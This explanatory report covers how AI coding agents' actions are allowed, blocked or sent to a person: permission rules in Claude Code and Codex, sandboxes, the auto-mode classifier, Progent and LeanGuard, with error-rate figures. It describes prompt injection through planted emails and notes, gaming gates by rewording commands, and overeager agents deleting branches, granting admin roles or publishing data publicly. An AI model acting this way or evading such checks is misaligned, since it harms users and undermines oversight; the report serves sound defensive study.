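# Hand-written and learned rules for judging risky AI agent actions, and human approval of new rules

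## How an agent's actions are allowed, blocked or sent to a person

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can do things as well as write. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent usually has a model, a system prompt that sets out what the agent is for, a memory of past interactions and data, and a set of tools. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent picks a travel reservation tool, takes the user's name and date of birth from its memory, searches for flights, supplies the credit card details and makes the booking.

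The model only produces text. In tool calling, it writes a structured request to run a named function with particular parameters, and other software carries out the request (*Before the Tool Call*, 2026). An action is one such request, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), a file edit, a web request or a bank transfer. A developer can put a check, called the gate, between the request and its execution. The gate lets the action run, blocks it, or asks a person first.

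Gates matter a good deal for coding agents, which write and run software. These agents often work on a developer's own machine, where a shell command can do nearly anything the developer can. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found safety controls ranging from essentially none to several layers.

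### Where the gate sits and what it can answer

Developers have some choice about when to involve a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common patterns. The software can pause before every consequential action, let the agent act and show a person the result afterwards, or let the agent run until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Review after the fact suits file edits in a project under version control, which keeps the earlier versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example. In auto mode, a model reviews risky actions in the user's place, but edits inside the project folder skip that review because the user can inspect them later. Reviewing a password leak afterwards can't undo it, so actions with irreversible effects like this have to be checked first.

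Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions describes one kind of rule for each of the three possible answers. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule holds it until the user confirms, and a deny rule blocks it. Ordinary software applies these rules, so instructing the model to avoid an action changes what it tries to do but not what the rules allow.

When an action matches more than one rule, the outcome depends on the order in which the rules are checked. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose a developer allows all commands of the version-control program git but wants a prompt before `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. In Claude Code, the prompt appears. In Docker's software, the allow rule matches first, so the push runs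 without a prompt unless the developer narrows that rule.

"Ask" also no longer always means asking a person. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

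### How a sandbox differs from a gate

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program, such as which folders it can write to and which websites it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Codex runs its sandbox by default on a developer's machine. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, note that Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

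The gate checks only the command an agent tries to run, not what other programs do once that command starts them. A rule that denies commands beginning with `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, will therefore not stop a script that deletes the same folders. The sandbox limits apply to the script too. In Anthropic's sandbox, a command and every process it starts can write only inside the current working folder unless the user grants more, and can connect only to approved internet domains. They can still read most of the computer.

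But a sandbox doesn't check the purpose of an action. It lets an agent fix a typo in the permitted folder, but also delete every file there. If the user has approved a large code-hosting site, the agent can upload confidential code to it. Some work also has to happen outside the sandbox, such as installing a package or updating a shared server. The gate has to judge those actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. A second model, acting as the gate, reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative, and the ratios depend on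 how strict the sandbox is, but they suggest that a sandbox can remove the need to review more than nine tenths of actions.

### Three questions about any gate

Gates on an agent's actions can differ in three separate ways. A person can write the criterion for deciding, or software can derive it from a log of past decisions. The criterion can be a readable rule or a model's judgement. A person may approve each action, a general rule, or nothing. The labels "rule-based", "AI-based" and "human-in-the-loop" tend to mix up these differences.

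The most familiar rules are readable ones written by people. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose default settings let an agent edit files in the user's project folders freely but require it to get approval before submitting any workflow. The agent must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because doing so could change its own permissions. For its own Codex agents, OpenAI uses a written network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

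A person can also write the criterion and have a model apply it. Auto-review, the OpenAI gate in the snapshot above, is a separate agent that judges each request by a security policy, the user's intent and the likely effect, normally without a person approving it.

Criteria from past decisions also come in both forms. The simplest example is a button. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can approve it and choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. The user has seen only one command, but the scope of the approved rule, meaning all the actions that match it, includes commands nobody has seen yet.

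Claude Code also has a tool that does this in bulk. *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* (Masaoka, 2026) describes how the tool scans up to 50 recent sessions and discards calls that change anything or could run arbitrary code. It then presents the remaining calls that occurred at least three times and merges them into the project's allow list. For Masaoka, the tool produced four new allow rules from 617 logged calls, all for searching or reading documentation.

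As an example of model judgement, Wu and colleagues trained a research prototype on the data-sharing decisions of 205 people. It predicts whether a user would let an agent share a given piece of data, based on that user's earlier choices and those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% of the time without any history for the user. A Claude Code command in Anthropic's *Commands* reference falls between the two forms. It drafts a description of the user's trusted systems from the project and recent sessions, the user reviews and saves the draft, and the auto-mode model then takes it into account.

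| Source of the criterion | Form | What a person approves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Readable rule | Each matching action | Submitting a scientific workflow |
| A person | Readable rule | Unfamiliar cases only | OpenAI's network policy |
| A person | Model's judgement | Nothing, as a rule | Auto-review in Codex |
| One past action | Readable rule | A general rule | "Don't ask again" in Claude Code |
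| A log | Readable rule | A list of rules, if the user checks it | The allow-list tool that Masaoka tried |
| A log | Model's judgement | A general description | Drafted notes on trusted systems |
| A log | Model's judgement | Nothing | The prototype of Wu and colleagues |

A log of approvals includes careless ones as well as careful ones. Anyone can read a rule and consider what else it would match, but they have to test a model on example cases to see how it judges them.

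### The two ways a gate can be wrong

A gate can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one. Two rates measure these errors:

False-negative rate = dangerous actions let through ÷ all dangerous actions

False-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

A gate that blocks every action has a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%, and one that allows every action has the reverse. If the gate sends an action to a person, that person decides whether it is allowed or blocked, so an inattentive approver can raise the system's false-negative rate by approving risky actions.

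In an invented example, an agent attempts 1,020 actions, of which 1,000 are harmless and 20 are dangerous. The gate gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold.

| Threshold for blocking | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 10 of 20 | 5 of 1,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
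| 50 | 4 of 20 | 30 of 1,000 | 20% | 3% |
| 20 | 1 of 20 | 150 of 1,000 | 5% | 15% |

Tightening the gate from 80 to 20 stops nine more dangerous actions but also causes 145 more false alarms. At the strictest setting, only about one in nine blocked actions is dangerous. This share is low mostly because dangerous actions are rare here, and it would be low even for quite a good gate.

Anthropic's auto mode shows the same trade-off with real data. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks those flags. Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so by a standard calculation the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9%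 to 30%.

Using a different model does not obviously help. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models, in ten configurations, judge the same 227 recorded actions. The configuration that best distinguished actions the user had authorised from those the user had not still missed 29% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

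When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request that specified exactly which objects the agent could touch, the pooled miss rate fell from 58% to 9% and the false-block rate from 25% to 9%. They took those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the figures show how a gate performs with complete instructions, which real users seldom give. Still, the trade-off between misses and false blocks holds only for a fixed amount of information, and a designer can look for ways to supply more.

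### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

In its post on auto mode, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a risky action. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. An agent can also misjudge the consequences of an action, for example by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Finally, a model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it wrote the post, though it tests each new model for it.

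A routine request can lead an agent to take a risky action. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies can exist both on the developer's own computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's stated reasons for blocking the deletion are that the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible.

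Here the agent was overeager. It could have issued the same command because it mistook a colleague's branch for its own, followed instructions in a planted note, or was trying to destroy the work. A gate that receives only the command cannot distinguish these causes, and blocking the command does not require it to. The gate does need information about whether the user authorised the deletion, which often nobody has written down. Across all of Yang and colleagues' test tasks, which included branch clean-up, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke restrictions that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

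One disagreement about gate design is whether written rules can separate harmful actions from harmless ones that look the same. For example, the command to delete a server branch is the same whether or not the user wanted the branch deleted. A rule might check who owns the branch, or send every such deletion to a person, but how well these rules work is disputed.

People also disagree about whether a person judges a general rule better than a single action. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they may not be reading them closely. But users can also be careless with general rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with `python`, a rule that permits almost any program.

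The remaining dispute is about gaming, which means getting a harmful action past a gate by changing how the action looks but not what it does. Testers at OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. A rule that matches text has a similar weakness, since the same command can often be written another way. How far people can game a gate that learned its criteria from data, and what limits the damage when they succeed, are empirical questions.

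## The case for rules written by hand

People who favour hand-written rules mostly want to know in advance what the gate will do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a rule language for agents. A small example rule, `inspect_transfer`, applies whenever an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the agent has to pause until the user confirms.

Ordinary software applies a hand-written rule, so the same transfer under the same circumstances always gets the same answer. A model's answer is less stable. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small change in wording can change an agent's decision even when the meaning stays the same.

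Every blocked action can also be traced to a named rule. If `inspect_transfer` holds up a payment to a landlord, the user can see which line caused the delay and edit that line. A model can generate a reason for a refusal, but editing that reason does not change its next decision.

Checking a rule takes little time or money. Wang and colleagues measured delays in milliseconds. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compares written rules with a model as the evaluator, notes that the model uses paid computation for every decision, while the rules have no such recurring cost once they are written.

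The last argument is that hand-written rules need not depend on what the agent says. Suppose a planted note leads an agent to insist that a customer has already agreed to a charge. A model judging the action might accept that claim, but a rule that looks up the customer's confirmation in a trusted record doesn't use it. A rule that matches the text of a command gives weaker protection, because the agent writes that text.

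*ToolGuardian* warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and a badly written rule makes the same mistake every time. But a predictable mistake is easier to find and fix. The two best-known coding agents both give developers a language for writing rules by hand.

### Permission rules in Claude Code

A Claude Code rule names a tool and, in parentheses, the uses of that tool it covers. In examples from Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, `Bash(npm run build)` matches one exact shell command, `Read(./.env)` matches reading one file, and `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` matches requests to one website. A space before an asterisk changes what the rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches the file-listing command `ls` with any options but not the unrelated program `lsof`, while `Bash(ls*)` matches both.

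Anthropic's sample settings file shows a typical use. It lets the agent run the project's tests but stops it from reading `.env` files and a folder called `secrets`, where developers often keep passwords.

When the agent proposes a shell command, Claude Code applies the rules roughly as follows:

1. It splits a compound command, which chains several commands on one line, into its parts. It also strips a few known wrappers, such as `timeout`, which only limits how long another command may run.
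2. It compares the parts with the deny rules. If any part matches, it blocks the whole line.
3. It compares the parts with the ask rules. If any part matches, it asks the user.
4. It lets the line run without a prompt if every part either matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands.
5. If some part meets neither condition, the permission mode decides. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, and in auto mode a model reviews the command.

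If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks for approval and does not assume that the command only reads.

A narrower allow rule does not override a broader deny rule. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that denies every `aws` command, the tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services. That rule also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command. This lets an administrator deny an action for a whole company, and no project's settings file can allow it again. However, on machines without company-managed settings or a company login, an extension that the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

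### Five rules and four commands

Suppose a developer maintains a software package, runs the agent in manual mode with the sandbox off, and writes these five rules.

| Rule | Decision | Pattern | What the command does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deny | `Bash(npm publish *)` | Releases the package to the public |
| 2 | Ask | `Bash(git push *)` | Sends changes to a shared server |
| 3 | Allow | `Bash(npm test *)` | Runs the project's tests |
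| 4 | Allow | `Bash(git commit *)` | Records changes on the developer's computer |
| 5 | Allow | `Bash(npm publish --dry-run)` | Shows what a release would contain, without releasing it |

The agent then proposes four commands.

| Command | Matching rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `npm test` | Only rule 3 matches | Runs |
| `npm publish --dry-run` | Rules 1 and 5 match, and deny comes first | Blocked |
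| `git commit -m "Fix typo" && git push` | Rule 4 matches the commit, and rule 2 matches the push | Asks the user |
| `npm test && npm install` | Rule 3 matches the tests, and no rule matches the installation | Asks the user |

The second result would probably annoy the developer, who wrote rule 5 to allow the dry run. Rule 5 has no effect while rule 1 exists. To allow this harmless exception, the developer would have to delete rule 1 and lose the firm block on a real `npm publish`. That command would then match no rule, so it would produce a prompt in manual mode, and a model would decide in auto mode.

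### Prefix rules in Codex

Codex rules govern commands that the agent wants to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules*, which calls the feature experimental, describes a single kind of rule, the `prefix_rule`. It matches the beginning of a command word by word. The first rule in the invented set could look like this in Codex:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["npm", "publish"],
    decision = "forbidden",
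    justification = "Ask the release manager to publish.",
    match = ["npm publish", "npm publish --dry-run"],
    not_match = ["npm test"],
)
```

The decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. The justification records why the rule exists, and Codex may show it when asking for approval or refusing a command. For `forbidden` rules, OpenAI advises using the justification to suggest what the agent could do instead.

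The last two fields are small tests. The author lists commands that the rule should match and commands that it should not, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. This can reveal a mistake in the pattern before the rule affects anything, but the tests cover only the examples the author thought to include. A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, reports which rules match a given command and the strictest decision among them.

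When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, with `forbidden` overriding `prompt` and `prompt` overriding `allow`. So a narrower `allow` rule for the dry run would fail in Codex too.

Codex is more cautious than Claude Code about splitting a line into separate commands. It splits only simple chains of plain words, and it treats a script that uses more advanced shell features as a single command. An `allow` rule for `git add` therefore doesn't permit such a script just because it contains `git add`.

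OpenAI (2026) has published two of the rules it uses for its own engineers' agents. One allows the agent to view or list proposed code changes on GitHub. The other allows three `kubectl` operations that inspect a group of servers. Both rules cover specific read-only operations and nothing else the same programs can do.

### Progent and the solver that compares policies

Many agent tools take structured requests instead of shell commands. A request to send an email, for instance, has separate fields, called arguments, for the recipient and the text. Progent, which Shi and colleagues built, applies rules to tool names and arguments. One rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any request that matches neither.

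The right set of rules, or policy, depends on the task and can change as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once it learns the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow posts only to that name. The agent then finds that one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

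Progent handles these changes by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Every other update counts as an expansion, even one that removes nine permissions and adds one. To decide which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, the solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. If one exists, the update needs approval.

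The solver cannot distinguish a good expansion from a bad one. Permission to post on Slack and permission to email the outsider are both expansions, so somebody has to approve the Slack permission and refuse the email one. The comparison also does not show that the first policy was already too broad.

In Progent, a model does most of the policy writing: it drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes every update. People write only the general rules that apply to all tasks. Shi and colleagues wrote a general list of harmless read-only tools for tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, but wrote no rules for a second benchmark, ASB.

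On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these results provide little evidence about the solver. They mostly measure how well a model can draft narrow rules and how much those rules help when software enforces them. When the researchers left the first policy unchanged throughout, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

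Human review reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read. Hand-written rules also reduced attack success on ASB to zero. Most of the model's failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. A person who already knew which tools to trust could supply information the model lacked.

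### LeanGuard and the calls it stopped

Some policies depend on facts outside the request. For example, an airline might let an agent cancel a booking only if the booking belongs to the customer, the flight has not left and the customer has confirmed the cancellation. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for such policies in *LeanGuard*. They wrote the gate's rules in Lean, a programming language also used for computer-checked mathematical proofs.

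Before each call, LeanGuard collects facts from the company's database and from a log of earlier events. It allows the call only if all four of these conditions hold:

- at least one permit covers the call;
- the call meets every requirement that applies;
- no forbid rule applies;
- no evidence that the rules need is missing or malformed.

The rules can also refer to the past. For example, they can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software always applies the rules according to their formal meaning, but the proof does not show that the rules express what the company wanted.

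LeanGuard's policies for retail, airline and telecom agents contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. A model drafted the rules from each company's written policy, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. LeanGuard's rules are therefore also only loosely "written by hand", although people approved the final version of each one and the rules stayed fixed after that.

The researchers tested five models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. They ran two versions of the gate, one that only refused a call and one that also told the agent which rule had failed and gave a hint. Across both versions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls.

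| Reason | Calls stopped | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing authorisation | 572 | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid call | 551 | Using a tool that belongs to the customer's own phone |
| Missing earlier step | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
| Policy prohibition | 313 | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| Conflict with the current state | 157 | Cancelling a flight that has already left |
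| Technical fault | 72 | A mismatch in how precisely the software recorded a price |

The counts add up to more than 1,702 because one call can fail for several reasons.

Most of these stops probably didn't prevent any harm. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 runs without a gate, they found hundreds of calls that broke a rule, but only 33 that had gone through and changed data. The true number may be higher, since they could not check in the replay whether customers had consented. Of the stopped calls, 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the company's policy.

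The gate modestly reduced task completion, from 72.7% without it to 68.9% when it refused calls without giving a reason. When the agent also learned which rule had failed, it completed 70.9% of tasks, close enough to 72.7% that the difference could be chance. This feedback also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated fewer refused requests. Tracing a block to a rule can therefore help the agent as well as the person who maintains the rules.

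Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on these tasks. Calls that broke the company rules took effect in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without any gate, a difference that could again be chance. LeanGuard's own figure had to be zero because the researchers used its rules to define a violation, so Progent's result is more informative. Progent derives permissions from what the user asks for, and a customer can easily ask for something the company does not allow.

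### What written rules cost

People who write rules by hand have to foresee each case. In a second LeanGuard test, on a benchmark of attacks called DTap, the gate let agents read data but not change it. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%. In half of the ordinary cases that failed only with the gate in place, it had refused to register a patient, which the rest of the medical task depended on. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the gate stopped most attacks and task completion stayed the same.

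When an agent attempts an action nobody foresaw, the outcome depends on the default. LeanGuard and Progent block the action, so the agent may fail at useful work. Claude Code in manual mode asks the user, which adds another prompt. A gate that allows everything except a list of forbidden actions allows the unforeseen action too, and the gate's owner may not notice.

Hand-written rules need more upkeep as the number of tools grows. For DTap, Sankar and colleagues had to review 199 tool contracts across seven fields of work, including 44 for telecom alone. A contract specifies what a tool accepts and what it can change, so each new tool needs its own. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written policies become increasingly hard to maintain for this reason.

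The person who writes the rules may also lack the necessary knowledge. According to *ActPlane* (2026), most rules need information about the project or task, which the agent has but a central security team may not. Users know their own projects better but may still write poor rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an experiment with 113 participants in which policies written by users blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or review by a model.

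The usual answer is to have a model draft the rules and keep software in charge of enforcing them. Several recent systems do this in different ways:

- *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy document into fixed checks on tool calls.
- *Sapien* (2026) has a model write a new policy for each task, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted.
- In ActGov, a model drafts rules from tool descriptions and records of past tasks and attacks, a solver searches for cases that would violate stated safety conditions, and administrators confirm the result.

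This reduces the writing, but people still have to use judgement. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of rules. Their own rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code and every traffic violation in their driving tests. Rules drafted by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87% of the unsafe code but prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. In robot tasks, o1's rules rarely flagged a safe action but missed 29% of the dangerous ones. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver can still check only the safety conditions that somebody has stated, and a reviewer can easily fail to notice that a rule is missing.

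Some restrictions cannot be expressed in the rule language at all. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code instructions in plain language. A model picked out 870 instructions about security. Yan estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 4.4% of them if a control had to cover the whole instruction, and about 16% by the loosest standard.

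A ban on `rails credentials`, which can display an application's passwords, translates directly into a deny rule. The instruction "Never commit secrets" doesn't, because a permission rule can't inspect a file for passwords. Another developer wanted the agent to run `npm publish` only when making a release. A deny rule would block every release, and an ask rule would interrupt every one.

These figures cover one product and exclude hooks, small programs that developers can add to make further checks. A richer language can also express much more, such as LeanGuard's rules about confirmation and earlier steps. But then the gate needs reliable access to those facts, and somebody has to build and maintain the connection. Yan's more immediate concern is that neither the file nor the agent shows a developer which instructions are enforced.

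Rules that match command text are also limited because they cover the usual way an agent writes a command, but not every way of using the same program. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for file and network restrictions that must hold however the command is written.

Rules that check structured arguments avoid part of this problem, since an email tool has a definite field for the recipient. A shell tool takes only a line of text, which could do almost anything. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls in the DTap tests because it could not determine what they would do, and nearly half of them were general shell commands. Coding agents usually need a shell, unlike customer-service agents, so their developers have to accept rules that cover only the usual commands or find another way to judge the rest.

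## The case for a model that judges each action

Whether a shell command is acceptable often depends on facts outside the command. In a case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A rule could forbid granting that role, but someone would have to think of the rule first, and it would also block an administrator who needed the role. A model can compare the role with the request and detect that it grants far more access than the user asked for. The auto-mode classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code, did so in this case.

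A model can also account for where data is going. When an upload to an internal drive failed, another agent at Anthropic tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The user wanted the report uploaded, but not publicly, and the classifier blocked the attempt. A model can also account for reversibility by treating deleting a scratch file differently from deleting a production database.

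A model can handle plain-language instructions more easily than a rule language can. Yan found that Claude Code's permission rules and other built-in controls could enforce only a small share of the security instructions in developers' CLAUDE.md files. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the auto-mode classifier reads those files, so it may be able to apply an instruction such as "never force push".

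Finally, a model doesn't get tired. In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

### How auto mode routes an action

Auto mode keeps the hand-written rules and adds a model behind them. Claude Code handles each action roughly as follows:

1. It applies the user's deny and ask rules. The classifier cannot override either kind.
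2. It allows tools that only read or search, along with actions that match a narrow allow rule.
3. It allows most file edits inside the project folder.
4. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, edits elsewhere on the computer and the launch of other agents.
5. The classifier's first stage answers yes or no to blocking, without any written reasoning. If the answer is no, the action runs.
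6. If the answer is yes, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

Both stages get the same prompt except for the last instruction, which tells the first stage to err on the side of blocking and the second to reason carefully. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only on the few that don't. The second stage can also reuse most of the first stage's computation from reading the prompt.

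Some allow rules would defeat this arrangement, such as one that covers every command starting with `python`. When auto mode is on, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that allow arbitrary code to run, and it restores them when the user leaves that mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

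### What the classifier receives

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't persuade the classifier to allow a risky action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was definitely its own, and a classifier that read this might accept the claim. Anthropic also removes tool results, the usual route for prompt injection, which keeps most planted text away from the classifier. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to redirect the agent.

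This choice has a drawback. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list of the user's jobs or guessed. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for protection against planted text.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. It did worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

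Since then, Anthropic has added a few selected facts to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now gets the current state of the project's files. Auto mode also checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public, private or trusted.

### Criteria that people wrote

The classifier's criteria come from a prompt that people at Anthropic wrote. The prompt contains more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security settings, running untrusted code and bypassing review on shared systems. A short list of exceptions permits harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing a package that the project already lists as a requirement.

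Users and administrators can add their own rules in ordinary sentences. One of Anthropic's examples allows deployments to a staging area (a copy of the system used for testing) because it "is isolated from production and resets nightly". By default, the classifier trusts only the current project folder and the servers linked to it, so a company has to describe its other systems before the classifier treats them as internal.

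The prompt specifies an order for these rules:

| Step | Type of criterion | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hard block rule | Blocks the action even if the user asked for it |
| 2 | Soft block rule | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request covers it |
| 3 | Exception | Lifts a matching soft block |
| 4 | Explicit request | Lifts any soft block that remains |

A force push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, matches a soft block rule. A user authorises one by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo". Sending confidential code to an outside service matches a hard block rule, so it stays blocked even if the user asks for it.

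The categories "learned" and "hand-written" therefore overlap. People wrote the criteria, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text applies them. An administrator can read and edit these criteria much as they would a permission rule.

The administrator loses a fixed interpretation. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it let through 13, then 10, then 16. Restrictions that a user states only in conversation are even weaker. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks pushes, but Claude Code may later shorten the conversation and drop that message. Anthropic recommends an ask or deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

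### After a block

A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually adds one attempt instead of ending the task.

Some agents will keep trying after a block, so Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the session instead.

### The March 2026 results

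Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

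The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of danger but also the least precise, because it comes from only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic attempts is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and compare different inputs, and a classifier often does somewhat worse on cases that weren't used to design it.

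In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Changes to the prompt didn't fix the problem without doing more harm than good.

### What the error rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier blocks about 8 of the dangerous actions and lets 2 through. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Even with that low rate, only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous.

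These proportions depend heavily on how often the agent tries something dangerous.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The example also shows why Anthropic accepts more misses in the second stage. With 10 dangerous actions, the first stage alone would catch about 9, but it would also block roughly 850 harmless actions. The second stage lets through about 800 of those harmless actions and about one more dangerous action.

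Whether two misses are acceptable depends on which actions were missed and what would have happened without the model. With no gate, all ten dangerous actions would run. A person who read every request carefully might stop more than eight, and Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

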